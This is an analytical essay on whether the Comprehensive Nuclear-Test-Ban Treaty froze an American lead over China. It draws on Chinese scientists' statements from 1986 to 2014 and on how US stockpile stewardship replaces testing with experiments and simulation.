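# China's concern that the nuclear test ban froze an American lead kept up by computer simulation

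## What does the test ban treaty prohibit, and why do weapons programmes run tests?

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) bans all nuclear explosions, whether for testing weapons or for any other purpose. Diplomats negotiated it in Geneva between January 1994 and August 1996. The UN General Assembly adopted the text on 10 September 1996 by 158 votes to 3, and it opened for signature two weeks later. China signed directly after the United States, the host country, as China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs recounts in *China's Signature on Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*. Thirty years on, China has not ratified the treaty, which is not in force.

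In the years around the negotiations, Chinese weapons scientists and officials argued that a ban would favour the states that had already tested most. Their argument contains two claims. The *freeze claim* is that a test ban freezes the existing lead of the states with the most tests. The *simulation claim* adds that the leader can keep advancing under the ban through computing and laboratory experiments, while the others cannot. Proposals to limit the training of AI models now raise a similar fear, that a limit would protect whoever is ahead when it starts. Judging either claim about the test ban requires knowing what a weapons programme gains from a nuclear explosion and what the treaty lets it do without one.

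### What designers learn from an explosion

In a test, a weapons laboratory sets off a nuclear device surrounded by instruments and records what happens. The nuclear reactions last about a millionth of a second and reach temperatures and pressures far beyond what ordinary laboratory equipment can produce. For decades, designers had no other way to see a whole weapon work.

Most often they wanted to know whether a new design worked. A crude weapon hardly needs this. The United States was confident enough in the simple design of the Hiroshima bomb to use it in 1945 untested, an example that appears in the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT, the Global Nuclear Test Moratorium, and New U.S. Threats*, a paper from a Washington group that campaigns for the treaty. Lighter and more powerful weapons are another matter. A state that wanted a thermonuclear weapon small enough for a long-range missile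 would probably not trust it, the Arms Control Association judges, without several tests of multiple kilotons each. (A kiloton is the explosive force of a thousand tons of TNT.)

Tests can also show whether an old design is still reliable. Explosives, plastics and metals age, and a factory that makes replacement parts decades later may not be able to make them exactly as before. The French government wrote in 2008 that it could not guarantee identical copies of its ageing warheads without nuclear testing. It therefore planned replacements based on a "robust warhead" concept, which its scientists had validated in their last test series, according to the National Research Council's *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2012), an expert assessment of the treaty's technical side for the United States.

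Weapons programmes also run tests for safety. Designers need to know that a fire, crash or stray bullet that sets off a warhead's conventional explosive will not also set off a nuclear explosion. These tests can be very small. Effects tests measure what a weapon's blast, heat and radiation do to ships, satellites, electronics or other warheads. Some tests have also had a political purpose, because an explosion shows other governments that a state has the bomb.

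How much a state gains from a nuclear test depends on how many it has run before. A 2002 study by the US National Academy of Sciences includes a table, reprinted by the Arms Control Association, of what states could hope to achieve with explosions of various sizes. With explosions of less than ten tons of TNT, a state with little experience could check a weapon's safety and not much more, whereas an experienced state could also prove a small and simple weapon. According to the National Research Council, the same study listed China alongside Russia as a country with "substantial prior testing experience", although China's 45 tests were few by American standards.

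Gregory Kulacki, who follows Chinese nuclear policy for the Union of Concerned Scientists, a US advocacy group, argues in *China Has the Most to Gain from New Nuclear Tests* (2025) that the more tests a programme has run, the less it learns from the next one. This partly weakens and partly supports the claim that the ban froze an American lead. The gap in knowledge between the United States and China is narrower than the gap in the number of tests, because the United States learned less from its nine-hundredth test than from its ninth. But China gives up more than the United States does when both stop testing, since at least in theory its designers had more left to learn.

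After a programme stops testing, it keeps its *test archive*, the recorded measurements from past explosions, which designers use to check their computer models. The National Research Council committee wrote that a state under a ban can confidently deploy only weapons "within the range of previously tested designs". The committee thought that all five of the older nuclear powers could maintain their arsenals, and probably modify them, within that range. The range differs from state to state, and this difference is the main technical basis for the claim that the ban froze an American lead.

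### How much each power tested

Five states count as nuclear-weapon states under the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which commits all its other members not to acquire nuclear weapons. The test totals below come from the Arms Control Association.

| State | Tests | First test | Last acknowledged test |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1,030 | 1945 | 23 September 1992 |
| Soviet Union (now Russia) | 715 | 1949 | 24 October 1990 |
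| France | 210 | 1960 | 27 January 1996 |
| United Kingdom | 45 | 1952 | 26 November 1991 |
| China | 45 | 1964 | 29 July 1996 |

Totals differ slightly between sources. The American figure rises to 1,054 with joint US-British tests included, and compilers also differ over how to count several devices fired together. The word "acknowledged" is needed because the US government alleges that China carried out a small test on 22 June 2020, which China denies.

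The United States ran nearly 23 tests for every Chinese one, although the number of tests is a rough guide to how much a country learned. Britain ran as many tests as China, but it carried out its underground tests jointly with the Americans, and its weapons establishment works closely with the US laboratories. Chinese designers had no comparable partner. Of China's 45 tests, 23 took place in the atmosphere and 22 underground.

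The China Academy of Engineering Physics (CAEP) developed and tested China's nuclear warheads and, according to Kulacki, is still responsible for their reliability. Its theory and computing arm is the Institute of Applied Physics and Computational Mathematics (IAPCM) in Beijing.

### What the treaty forbids and what it allows

Earlier treaties restricted nuclear testing without ending it. The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 banned explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, which moved its members' tests underground. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 capped American and Soviet underground tests at 150 kilotons. The *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* (CTBT, 1996) also bans underground tests of any size. Under Article I, in the Centre for International Law's edition, each state promises never to conduct "any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion",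 to prevent such explosions on territory it controls, and not to help or encourage anyone else to carry one out.

The words "any other nuclear explosion" are meant to cover so-called peaceful explosions, such as those used for excavation. Any nuclear explosion can yield military knowledge, so exempting civil ones would have left a large loophole. For much of the negotiation, China wanted to keep open the option of peaceful explosions. Its request survives only in a clause of Article VIII, which lets a review conference, ten years after the treaty enters into force, consider permitting them if a member asks. The conference would have to agree by consensus, and the treaty would then need an amendment, which any single member could block.

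The treaty deliberately does not define "explosion". The United States decided at the outset that a technical definition was unnecessary and probably troublesome, according to *Article I*, a US government analysis on the Federation of American Scientists' website. The accepted meaning, known as the *zero-yield* reading, comes from the negotiating record and from President Clinton's announcement in August 1995 that the United States would seek a ban that allowed no explosions, however small. The Congressional Research Service (2024) quotes the State Department's version, which requires states to refrain from "any test that produces a self-sustaining, supercritical chain reaction of any kind".

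When an atom of uranium or plutonium splits, it releases neutrons, which can split further atoms. If each round of splitting sets off a larger one, the reaction is supercritical and grows very fast. If each round is smaller than the last, the reaction dies out. The treaty allows *subcritical experiments*, in which scientists may shock plutonium with conventional explosives and study how it behaves, so long as no self-sustaining chain reaction follows. Whether an experiment is allowed therefore depends on the kind of reaction, regardless of how much energy it releases. A supercritical experiment with the force of a few kilograms of TNT is banned even though no distant seismometer would detect it. Specialists call such very small nuclear explosions hydronuclear tests.

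The treaty's supporters overstate how certain it is that everyone has always read it this way. The National Research Council reported in 2012 "some dispute" over whether Russia considered hydronuclear tests of up to 100 kilograms compliant. But Russia's deputy foreign minister co-wrote an article in 2017 stating that the ban applies whatever the yield, and the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026) describes zero yield as the shared understanding of all five powers. The remaining doubt concerns explosions that the association considers too small to be of much military value to a state as advanced as China, Russia or the United States.

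The treaty permits a wide range of work. According to the US analysis of Article I, this includes computer modelling, experiments with pulsed reactors, research on explosives and nuclear materials, subcritical experiments, and laser fusion, in which powerful beams ignite fuel pellets a few millimetres across. Under the same analysis, states may also prepare for a test, as long as they do not carry it out. Negotiators rejected a proposal to ban preparations because they found such a ban hard to define and costly to verify. The United States also opposed the ban because it wanted to keep its own ability to resume testing. Most of the permitted activities belong to *stockpile stewardship*, the US programme that uses computing, experiments and inspection to keep nuclear weapons reliable without test explosions.

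The United States holds that the treaty permits even the "design, development, production, and remanufacture of nuclear weapons", provided there is no nuclear explosion. This seems to conflict with the treaty's preamble, in which the parties recognise that ending nuclear explosions constrains "the development and qualitative improvement of nuclear weapons". The preamble's wording was a compromise. The Acronym Institute, a British disarmament research group, reported in 1997 that France, Britain and the United States had refused to name limits on weapon development as an aim of the treaty, but reluctantly accepted them as a consequence.

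The CTBT restrains weapon development only where it depends on explosions, so it leaves members free to use other methods, such as computer simulation. A treaty meant to stop weapon development altogether might also have restricted supercomputers or laser facilities. All members have the same legal right to use these methods, but they did not all have the same equipment or the same archive of past test data to check the results against.

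### Signature, ratification and the 44 states

A government that signs a treaty states its intention to join. It becomes bound by the full terms only once it has ratified the treaty and the treaty is in force. *Ratification* is a second formal act that follows each country's constitutional process. It needs the consent of two-thirds of the Senate in the United States and goes to the National People's Congress in China.

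Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state that has signed a treaty but not ratified it must not act against the treaty's "object and purpose" until it makes clear that it does not intend to join. In September 2016 the five nuclear-weapon states jointly declared that a nuclear test would go against the CTBT's object and purpose. China and the United States have signed but not ratified, so they are obliged not to test. This obligation is weaker than the one they would have as full members, and either government can end it by announcing that it will not ratify.

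By September 2026, 188 states had signed the CTBT and 179 had ratified it, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Bill Clinton Signs the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*. That would be more than enough to bring most treaties into force, but under Article XIV the CTBT takes effect only 180 days after 44 particular states, listed in Annex 2, have all ratified it. These states took part in the final year of negotiations as members of the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, and also appeared in the International Atomic Energy Agency's lists of countries with nuclear power or research reactors. The list was meant to include every state with the technical means to build a bomb. Any one of the 44 can therefore keep the treaty out of force indefinitely, however many other states ratify it.

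Nine of these *Annex 2 states* have not ratified the treaty. Mukhatzhanova and Alvira, in *Key Issues for the 2026 NPT Review Conference*, list China, Egypt, Iran, Israel, Russia and the United States as having signed but not ratified it, and India, Pakistan and North Korea as having done neither. Russia ratified the treaty but withdrew its ratification in 2023. Members have held conferences about every two years since 1999 to press the remaining states to ratify, with little result.

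The treaty's organisation in Vienna runs a worldwide network of over 300 monitoring stations, which detected all six North Korean tests. But it cannot send inspectors to a suspected test site until the treaty is in force. Outsiders therefore have no agreed way to settle an accusation about an explosion too small for the stations to identify with confidence. Meanwhile, each of the five powers observes its own *moratorium*, a declared halt to testing that its government can lift whenever it chooses.

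## What did Chinese scientists and officials say a ban would do?

### The 1986 proposal

Chinese weapons designers began to worry about a test ban ten years before China signed one. In 1986 the physicist Deng Jiaxian, a former director of the Ninth Academy (now CAEP), was dying of cancer. He called two colleagues to his hospital bedside: Yu Min, who headed the theoretical work on China's new warheads, and Hu Side, a weapons scientist. Together they wrote a report urging the Communist Party's Central Committee to speed up nuclear testing while China could still test.

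*Red China's "Capitalist Bomb"* (Ray 2015) reconstructs the episode largely from the scientists' biographies and memoirs. In July 1985 the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, halted Soviet nuclear tests and challenged President Reagan to sign a treaty banning them. The Chinese designers feared that Reagan would accept. In December 1984 they had successfully tested the physics behind two new weapons, a miniaturised warhead and a neutron bomb, which kills mainly by radiation. But the device they exploded was unsuitable as a weapon, and China then tested nothing for 30 months. In 1986 Yu Min told the academy's new director that after ten years of research on miniaturisation they still had to turn the designs into usable warheads. A ban at that point would have stopped them before they had done so.

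In Ray's account, the three scientists warned that the other nuclear powers could soon have no more need for tests, and that political pressure for a ban could grow. They said China should finish its small warhead before a ban came. They bypassed the bureaucracy and used personal ties to get their report to Deng Xiaoping, China's paramount leader. The Central Committee approved it and provided the money.

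The designers got their tests, but few at first. China exploded two devices in 1987 and 1988, compared with five between 1982 and 1984. It exploded eleven more from 1990 to 1996, and Ray thinks these were most likely meant to develop small warheads for new long-range missiles. The work seems to have succeeded. Drawing on Chinese sources new to Western scholarship, Zhang concludes in *The Untold Story of China's Nuclear Weapon Development and Testing* that China can make smaller and lighter warheads than some analysts had suggested.

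Later retellings of the 1986 report often give two reasons why the superpowers could do without further tests: their designs were close to the theoretical limit, and they could simulate tests. Ray's account fits the first reason, since a state near the limits of design has little use for more tests, but it does not mention computers. The report is therefore good evidence that Chinese designers held an early version of the freeze claim, but weak evidence for the simulation claim unless the Chinese text confirms the retellings.

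Even the part about the freeze may reflect when the biographies behind Ray's account were written. They began to appear in 2000, soon after a committee of the US Congress had accused China of stealing American warhead designs, and Ray notes that they all stress Chinese self-reliance. The biographers also knew by then that the ban had come, and hindsight may have led them to make the warning sound sharper than it was.

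### Why stopping together would cost China more

The three scientists assumed that the superpowers needed further tests less than China did. Kulacki himself makes this argument from diminishing returns today. A programme's first explosions settle the large questions of whether a fission bomb works, whether it can ignite a thermonuclear second stage, and how small the first stage can be and still ignite the second. Yu Min compared work on the last of these to "drawing near a precipice". Later explosions mostly refine the answers. A late starter would therefore have caught up to some extent if both countries had gone on testing, but it cannot do so by testing if both stop on the same day.

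Suppose, for illustration, that a programme's knowledge grows with the logarithm of its number of tests, so that each doubling adds the same amount. With 1,030 American tests and 45 Chinese ones, the gap is the natural logarithm of 1,030/45, or about 3.1. If each country carried out another 45 tests, the gap would shrink to the logarithm of 1,075/90, or about 2.5. On these assumptions, if both countries stopped testing instead, China would lose the chance to close about a fifth of the gap.

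But this result requires the two countries to test at the same rate, which they had never done. If each had kept to its historical average for another ten years, the United States would have added about 220 tests and China about 14. The gap would then have been about 3.05, hardly smaller than before. So stopping both countries' tests hurts the late starter only if the leader would otherwise have slowed down on its own. Deng Jiaxian and his colleagues expected such a slowdown when they wrote that the others would soon no longer need to test.

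### The Beijing meeting of June 1993

By 1993 a ban was a real prospect. The United States had not tested since the previous September, and Congress had allowed at most 15 more tests, including three British ones, before the end of September 1996. After that, the United States could test only if another country did. From 1 to 4 June, six Americans met about 25 Chinese experts at IAPCM in Beijing to discuss a ban. The Natural Resources Defense Council, a US environmental group that wanted a ban, sponsored the visit. Its delegation included the physicist Richard Garwin and Ray Kidder, who had retired from the Livermore weapons laboratory. Their host was Hu Side, by then the deputy director of CAEP.

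The account of what they said is in the Natural Resources Defense Council's *The Comprehensive Test Ban*. Christopher Paine, one of the visitors, compiled it from his own notes and those of his colleagues, not all of whom were able to check the final draft. The Chinese spoke through an interpreter who told the Americans that his speciality was Africa. Hu Side asked that nothing reach the newspapers, presumably because the American press had earlier printed Chinese scientists' personal views, to the dismay of officials in Beijing. He agreed only to a report with limited circulation among arms control specialists and in the US government. The promise of confidentiality probably made the speakers franker, but small differences of wording in the notes are not strong evidence of what they meant.

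Most of the Chinese complaints were about fairness. One participant, Li Bin, said that the United States had tested about 1,000 times and China about 40, and that the Americans now wanted 15 more tests for the safety of their own weapons. Li argued that other countries might have their own reasons to test, so the United States should not set the timetable alone. Liu Gongliang, of IAPCM, wanted the United States to lead by stopping its own tests without asking other countries to stop theirs. Liu also had "low confidence" in American and Russian sincerity, and thought it would take three to five years to judge it.

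Chen Xueyin, a senior weapons scientist at the academy, came closest to saying that a ban would freeze the American lead. Chen said a country could not use a test ban to "limit other countries and preserve one's own superiority". Chen argued that even in 2003, after the cuts they had agreed, Washington and Moscow would have roughly ten times as many nuclear weapons as Britain, France or China, so a ban could "only freeze" the situation.

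The inequality Chen describes here is in warhead numbers, which a test ban does not freeze. Under the CTBT, China may build as many warheads of a tested design as it likes. Chen argued that a ban without deep disarmament would leave the imbalance in place and that the weaker states would be asked to accept it. In the same talk, Chen also said that advanced warheads, especially thermonuclear ones, need nuclear tests, and that a ban has "very important effects" at this stage of development. Together, these remarks amount to the freeze claim as later writers have understood it, although Chen did not explicitly connect them.

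A Chinese participant at the meeting, whom the notes do not identify, asked whether a fixed quota, such as 20 tests with no time limit, would be more reasonable than a deadline three years away. Liu Gongliang listed similar possibilities, including one or two tests a year for each nuclear power. China would have learned more from an equal quota than the United States would have, so the proposal would have suited a country that believed testing had diminishing returns. Liu gave a different reason for annual limits, arguing that they would hold back the development of new weapons and direct attention to safety and reliability.

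Other remarks make the Chinese position look less desperate. Robert Norris, an American who compiled histories of nuclear arsenals, suggested that China had tested so little because its few types of warhead did not require many tests. Hu Side said he personally agreed. If so, the number of tests partly reflects how much each country wanted to build, and it exaggerates how far China lagged. Over lunch Chen told the Americans that China was working on insensitive high explosives, which are much less likely to go off in a fire or a crash, and needed "only a few" more tests. A country that expected a ban to leave it permanently inferior would probably have wanted more. But the Chinese had good reason not to describe their programme fully to American visitors, and according to Ray's chronology the meeting took place in the middle of the eleven tests for new missile warheads.

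The ban was a secondary issue for some of those present. Du Shuhua, who spoke about verification, considered a promise by all nuclear powers not to use nuclear weapons first more important than an end to testing. Du said China could consider stopping its tests by a fixed date if the other powers made that promise.

### What the Beijing experts said about computers

Tan Han, a research fellow at a Chinese institute for international studies, asked in Beijing whether one could assume that the United States could guarantee its weapons without any more explosions if modelling replaced real tests. Tan, who had worked at the disarmament conference in Geneva, admitted to knowing little about the technical side but had read that both the United States and Russia had developed simulated testing and computer modelling.

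Paine answered that simulation and archived test data together would be enough to maintain existing weapons. He said Americans disagreed about how far designers could go in creating new weapons with computer modelling alone. Garwin later said a laboratory might train young designers under a ban by having them compute old tests with new tools. Paine's editorial note explains that trainees would model a past explosion without knowing the result, then compare their answer with the measurements. The Americans had records of about 1,000 tests and some 90 types of weapon for this purpose, while a Chinese designer would have had 38 tests.

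None of the Chinese took up this difference. Hu Side, who sounded more doubtful than afraid, next asked how the Americans would keep capable designers if they held a large stockpile and never tested it. Later he remarked that experts in the American laboratories did not accept that a smaller range of warheads would remove the need for tests.

Chen went further and argued that a ban would weaken every state's confidence in its weapons. On the first day, Chen said that nuclear weapons are so complicated that it is very hard to trust them for the 30 to 50 years the Americans intended to keep theirs. In a prepared talk two days later, Chen described a strict ban, covering even tests to maintain the arsenal, as a step towards abolition, because states could no longer improve their weapons and would lose confidence in the old ones over time. If Chen is right, the American arsenal would decay along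 with the others, and simulation would not preserve the American lead.

The notes record one confusing answer from Chen. Asked whether he really believed that confidence would fall without testing, he said that Kidder held the same opinion, as did Harold Brown and John Foster, two former directors of Livermore. Kidder held nearly the opposite opinion, and had just told the meeting that American weapons were robust. He thought that either Chen was mistaken or the translation was wrong, since all four men agreed instead on the military value of very small tests. Chen's longer statements about confidence do not depend on this answer.

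Chen, one of China's senior weapons scientists, also told American visitors that laboratory experiments without nuclear explosions would not be enough to develop new weapons. Research on inertial confinement fusion, the field that includes laser fusion, went against the purpose of a test ban, Chen said, but states could not in practice prohibit it because it also had civilian uses. Chen added that such research was still a long way from producing a weapon, and that to get there "you need nuclear tests". How well this judgement has held up depends on how far computers and laser facilities have advanced since then.

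The Chinese did fear an American advantage in the technology for detecting violations of a ban. Du Shuhua wanted every country to have the same verification technology, so that one or two states could not draw one-sided conclusions from data that only they possessed. According to the summary of the Chinese position, states should also treat any verification technique not available to all as illegal. Nobody at the meeting made similar demands about computers that model weapons.

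### Simulation as advice to China

In the same year, a Chinese specialist writing in the journal of Fudan University in Shanghai recommended that China itself use simulation (Shen, 1993, *克林顿政府对中国核试验可能产生的影响*, "The Clinton administration's possible influence on China's nuclear tests"). Shen also called it plainly unfair to demand that China stop testing at once. By Shen's count, China had carried out 38 tests, just under 2 per cent of the world's total, and the United States 936, or nearly 48 per cent. Shen reasoned that if the Americans still had problems with safety and reliability after almost a thousand tests, China's warheads probably had similar problems that only tests could solve.

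This argument runs counter to the one about diminishing returns, because it assumes that even a state with a thousand tests has more to learn from the next one. Shen also reported that the United States intended to develop a nuclear weapon that would attack mobile land-based missiles with a pulse of microwaves. Designers would have to learn about a new kind of weapon from the start, and a ban would obstruct that. China was then designing a warhead for a road-mobile missile that Kulacki describes as the backbone of its later force. A ban might therefore have spared China a new threat as well as preventing its own tests, though Shen did not draw this conclusion.

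Shen saw three options for Beijing. China could insist on its sovereign right to continue testing, but risk being blamed if the treaty failed. It could declare a moratorium, but lose valuable years. Or it could plan, openly or not, to join the other powers in a treaty and stop testing by about 1996, which would give Chinese diplomats the initiative but put heavy pressure on the weapons engineers. Shen's suggestions for the remaining years included using one warhead design for both land-based and submarine missiles. The fifth suggestion was to shift the emphasis to methods that need no nuclear explosion, including zero-yield experiments and computer simulation of the separate processes in a nuclear blast.

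Shen did not discuss whether Chinese computers were adequate or whether 38 tests had produced enough data for them. Still, the advice makes sense only if China could use simulation too. It relies on the part of the simulation claim that says computing can replace some tests, but not on the rest, that only the leader benefits.

A Chinese official took much the same attitude the following year. William Perry, the US defense secretary, visited Beijing in October 1994 and discussed exchanging information on simulation as a way to remove the need for tests. According to the Los Angeles Times' *China Plans 'a Few More' Nuclear Tests* (1994), a senior Foreign Ministry official with long experience of arms control said that China was interested. The official thought the idea appealed to all five nuclear powers, but that countries without nuclear weapons would probably oppose it as another form of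 proliferation. The official did not describe simulation as an American weapon against China.

The same official said China needed a few more tests "just to show that we can do it", so that no one would try to blackmail it. Others in Beijing were giving reporters a different argument, that China had the fewest warheads of the five powers and needed tests to close the technological gap.

The government's own statement was more general. In a November 1995 white paper on arms control, the Information Office of the State Council (1995) accused the major nuclear powers of "directing the spearhead of arms control at the developing countries" and complained that they were still developing nuclear weapons. Neither the United States nor Russia had exploded one for at least three years, so the complaint could be read as a hint that they were advancing by other means. But the office did not say how,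 and it made the charge alongside others about missile defence and arms exports. It supported a test ban treaty by 1996.

### What they said after China signed

Sun Xiangli had attended the 1993 meeting as a graduate student at IAPCM. By 1997 she was a physicist in the institute's arms control division, and that year she published a paper through Stanford University on what a test ban meant for Chinese security. Gill and Medeiros, in *Foreign and Domestic Influences on China's Arms Control and Nonproliferation Policies* (2000), cite it when describing the military and weapons-laboratory side of China's internal debate over the treaty. People on that side did not oppose a ban as such, but they thought that China was "not technically ready" to sign. They wanted more tests because the other powers had carried out many more, and more sophisticated, ones. This is the technical part of the claim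 that a ban would freeze the American lead, without Chen's complaint about warhead numbers. Gill and Medeiros also cite Sun's paper on the benefits that China could expect from the treaty.

Gill and Medeiros then give what is probably the clearest report of a Chinese worry about American methods. They write that a "particular concern" was how confident the United States was that it could keep its weapons safe and reliable without tests, thanks to the money and technical effort behind stockpile stewardship. They attribute this worry to Chinese strategists and nuclear scientists as a group, but they quote nobody and cite no separate source for it, so a reader cannot tell whether it comes from Sun's paper, their interviews or their own understanding of the debate.

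Even taken at face value, the passage supports only half of the simulation claim, that the Americans could preserve what they had. In Gill and Medeiros's account, the technological gap might widen because of American missile defence, which could stop the few Chinese missiles that survived a first strike. They do not report any Chinese fear that supercomputers would produce better American warheads.

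The later statements are about why the superpowers wanted a ban. In 2002 Kulacki, on a first visit to IAPCM, heard an impassioned talk by a scientist who had played a key role in China's testing programme. The scientist told colleagues that the moral and environmental reasons some American and Russian advocates gave for the treaty were not the real ones, and that the two superpowers wanted to end testing to lock in their large advantage over China. Kulacki does not name the speaker and published the story only in 2025. But the speaker was addressing Chinese weapons scientists, not bargaining with a foreign government, so the view is more likely to have been sincere.

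Sha Zukang, who became China's chief negotiator for the treaty in 1995, is the most senior person to make the charge in public. In *US can untie the nuclear knot*, an article for the state-owned *China Daily*, Sha (2014) counted 1,032 American tests, more than half the world's total. Sha recalled that the United States had pressed Britain, France and China to stop testing and had then failed to ratify the treaty. "Obviously", Sha concluded, the United States aimed to secure the "overwhelming superiority" of its arsenal "both in quantity and quality".

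Even if a ban favours the United States, the history that Shen set out in 1993 makes it hard to believe that Washington wanted one for that reason. American governments had resisted a ban for most of the preceding decades, and the American weapons laboratories were slow to see it as a way to preserve their country's lead. In January 1991, 74 states voted to continue work on turning the partial test ban of 1963 into a complete one, and only the United States and Britain voted against. Congress forced the change of policy in 1992 by attaching a halt to testing to a spending bill that also contained money for a large particle accelerator in Texas. According to Shen, President Bush signed the bill because he needed Texan votes.

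Sha's argument holds up better against this objection than the 2002 speaker's does, because it rests partly on what the United States did after 1996. A state that stays outside the treaty while others observe it does have more freedom than they do. But this part of the argument is about American conduct, and it would hold regardless of the number of past tests.

### How well each claim is documented

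There is good evidence that Chinese insiders thought a test ban would freeze an American lead. Warhead designers, a scientist speaking to colleagues and China's chief negotiator all said so between 1986 and 2014. Their statements reached outsiders through largely independent sources (Chinese biographies, American meeting notes, a visitor's memory and a signed newspaper article), so an error in one would not discredit the rest. But Deng Jiaxian and his colleagues were worried about unfinished designs, while Chen was worried about the number of warheads and Sha about American intentions. Citing this as "China's view" is therefore ambiguous unless the specific concern is named.

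The evidence for the simulation claim is much weaker. The belief that Americans could maintain their weapons without tests appears in Tan Han's question and in Gill and Medeiros's summary, so some Chinese experts very probably held it. No named Chinese speaker in this material expresses the stronger belief that the United States would go on improving its weapons by computer while China stood still. Chen, the weapons scientist who addressed the subject most directly, thought that without tests American weapons would lose credibility and laboratory results could not be turned into weapons. Chinese-language sources may contain better evidence. The full text of the 1986 report would be the first place to look, because three of China's leading designers wrote it for their own leaders and had no foreign audience to persuade.

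## How can computers and laboratory experiments stand in for tests?

When Tan Han asked in Beijing whether modelling could replace nuclear explosions, the Americans did not yet have a finished method. A month later, in July 1993, President Clinton extended the US moratorium on nuclear testing and told the Department of Energy, which owns the US weapons laboratories, to find other ways of keeping confidence in the country's weapons. The department responded with a programme called stockpile stewardship. Its scientists study parts of a nuclear explosion in separate experiments, none of which can replace a test on its own, and use computer models to put the parts together.

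### From inspection to certification

A modern nuclear weapon works in two stages. In the *primary*, conventional explosives squeeze a piece of plutonium, the *pit*, until a chain reaction runs through it. A casing traps the X-rays from this first explosion, and their energy sets off the *secondary*, which supplies most of the weapon's force. If the primary weakens with age, it may fail to set off the secondary, so designers worry about the primary most.

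Stewardship starts with engineers taking sample weapons apart to look for corrosion, cracks and other changes. They can test the electronics, batteries and most other parts directly. According to notes circulated by the Natural Resources Defense Council, Garwin told the Beijing meeting that all the flaws found in a well-tested stockpile are detected through inspection and non-nuclear tests.

Once inspectors find a change, scientists have to work out whether it matters. The largest unknown was how plutonium ages, because no plutonium metal was much more than 50 years old when the programme began. As plutonium decays it leaves helium inside the metal, and many experts expected the helium bubbles to merge into voids and weaken it. Scientists made samples age faster by adding plutonium-238, which decays more quickly, and the voids did not appear. In 2006 the laboratories estimated that most types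 of pit would last 85 years or more, according to *The Big Science of Stockpile Stewardship* (Reis, Hanrahan and Levedahl, 2016). Victor Reis set the programme up and the other two worked for the agency that runs it, so they are judging their own work. But they also report that the main gap in 2016 was incomplete data on how aged plutonium behaves when explosives crush it.

Every experiment the treaty allows leaves out part of a real explosion. At Los Alamos, a machine called DARHT takes X-ray pictures of a full-scale primary as it implodes, but with a harmless metal in place of the plutonium. In Nevada, scientists implode real plutonium in subcritical experiments, but in reduced amounts. The lasers of the National Ignition Facility (NIF) at Livermore bring fusion fuel to temperatures and pressures like those in a weapon, but in a tiny capsule.

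Computer models have to fill the gaps left by laboratory experiments. They calculate how metal flows, how radiation travels and how fast the nuclear reactions proceed, using properties measured in those experiments. Designers then check the models against records of past nuclear tests.

In the last step, the directors of the three weapons laboratories and the commander of US Strategic Command assess the weapons every year and state whether a nuclear test would help to resolve any problem. A 2026 analysis by the Hoover Institution, a research institute at Stanford University, describes this procedure. If a weapon has a fault, the laboratories can replace the part or refurbish the whole warhead in a *life extension programme*. They can also tell the president that the country needs to test again, but they have not done so. According to the Hoover analysis, no American official has argued that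 the United States needs tests for technical reasons, even since President Trump called for new ones in October 2025.

### Why the test archive matters

A weapons model contains approximations, and designers tune its adjustable values until the calculations match past tests. The tuned model should then work well for weapons that resemble the tested ones, but errors hidden by the tuning can reappear in a very different design.

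The American laboratories judge whether a weapon will work by comparing its margin with the uncertainty of the prediction. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a secondary needs at least 10 units of energy and the model predicts that the primary will deliver 15, a margin of 5. If tests of similar primaries show that the model is accurate to within 2 units, the secondary will get at least 13 and the weapon should work. If nobody has ever exploded a similar primary, the error might be as large as 8 units, so the secondary might get only 7 and the weapon could fail. A faster computer reduces errors that come from crude calculation, but not errors that come from physics no one has measured.

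American designers had predicted the force of primaries remarkably well, even in the first test of a new design, according to *Nuclear Testing and the 1992 Moratorium* (Marsh, 1993), a report for the US Navy. Kidder told the Beijing meeting that the predictions had almost always been good, and that the few exceptions were more radical designs that people had already suspected were riskier.

The history of NIF shows that a country with a thousand nuclear tests and some of the world's fastest computers could be badly wrong about something it had never ignited. When the laboratories planned NIF, they thought, based on their best models, that its lasers could ignite a fuel capsule. Experiments began around 2010 but did not achieve ignition until December 2022. Uneven laser light and small defects in the capsules had distorted the implosions far more than scientists expected, as Reis and colleagues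 explain. Even the plastic film that held a capsule in place, about a ten-thousandth of a millimetre thick, affected the implosions. These failures do not show that the models are wrong about warheads, because warheads tolerate imperfections much better than the capsules do.

The same computer is therefore more useful to the United States, which has conducted 1,030 tests, than to China, which has conducted 45. If both countries ran the same models on the same machines, American designers could check the models against tests of many more kinds of weapon and would know better where they fail.

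But the ratio of 23 to 1 exaggerates this advantage. Many American tests measured blast effects or repeated earlier designs with small changes, and these add little to a model. China also needs less from its archive if it only wants to maintain its existing warheads, since it presumably has test records for those types. The American archive helps most with a design that China has never tried but the United States has tried in the same or nearly the same form.

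According to the Hoover Institution analysis, which draws on the National Research Council's findings, even the American archive has limits that small new explosions would not remove. Tests with yields of one to a hundred tons would let the United States, Russia or China partly check their models and develop low-yield weapons. But to develop a new type of strategic weapon outside their test experience, they would probably still need several multi-kiloton explosions.

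### The price of a test ban

The United States could have chosen a much smaller programme than stockpile stewardship, whose central aim was to improve predictions of how weapons would perform. In a 1987 report, Kidder recommended preparing for a ban by inspecting weapons and keeping the people and materials needed to rebuild them. Congress put the idea into law the following year as the Test Ban Readiness Program. It included research to preserve expertise, but Marsh notes that this research was not supposed to improve the laboratories' ability to predict a weapon's performance.

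One reason for the larger programme was political. The weapons laboratories had traditionally opposed a comprehensive ban, and their opinion carried weight in Congress. Reis became the Energy Department's assistant secretary for defence programmes in August 1993, a month after Clinton's decision. He recalled in an interview, *The architect of stockpile stewardship* (Spivey, 2020), that he asked each laboratory's director to send a senior weapons designer and a senior scientist to a private meeting. He told them they would probably build no more new weapons and carry out no more tests. In return they got a very hard scientific problem, and Reis said the laboratories "really couldn't help themselves because that's what scientists love to do".

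They also got money. The group recommended a major new facility and a powerful computer for each of the three laboratories, at an estimated $4 billion to $5 billion a year for ten years. According to Reis and colleagues, this was about what the testing programme had cost. Critics thought it was more. The Los Alamos Study Group, which campaigns against nuclear weapons, put the Cold War average for comparable work at $3.7 billion a year in 1997 dollars.

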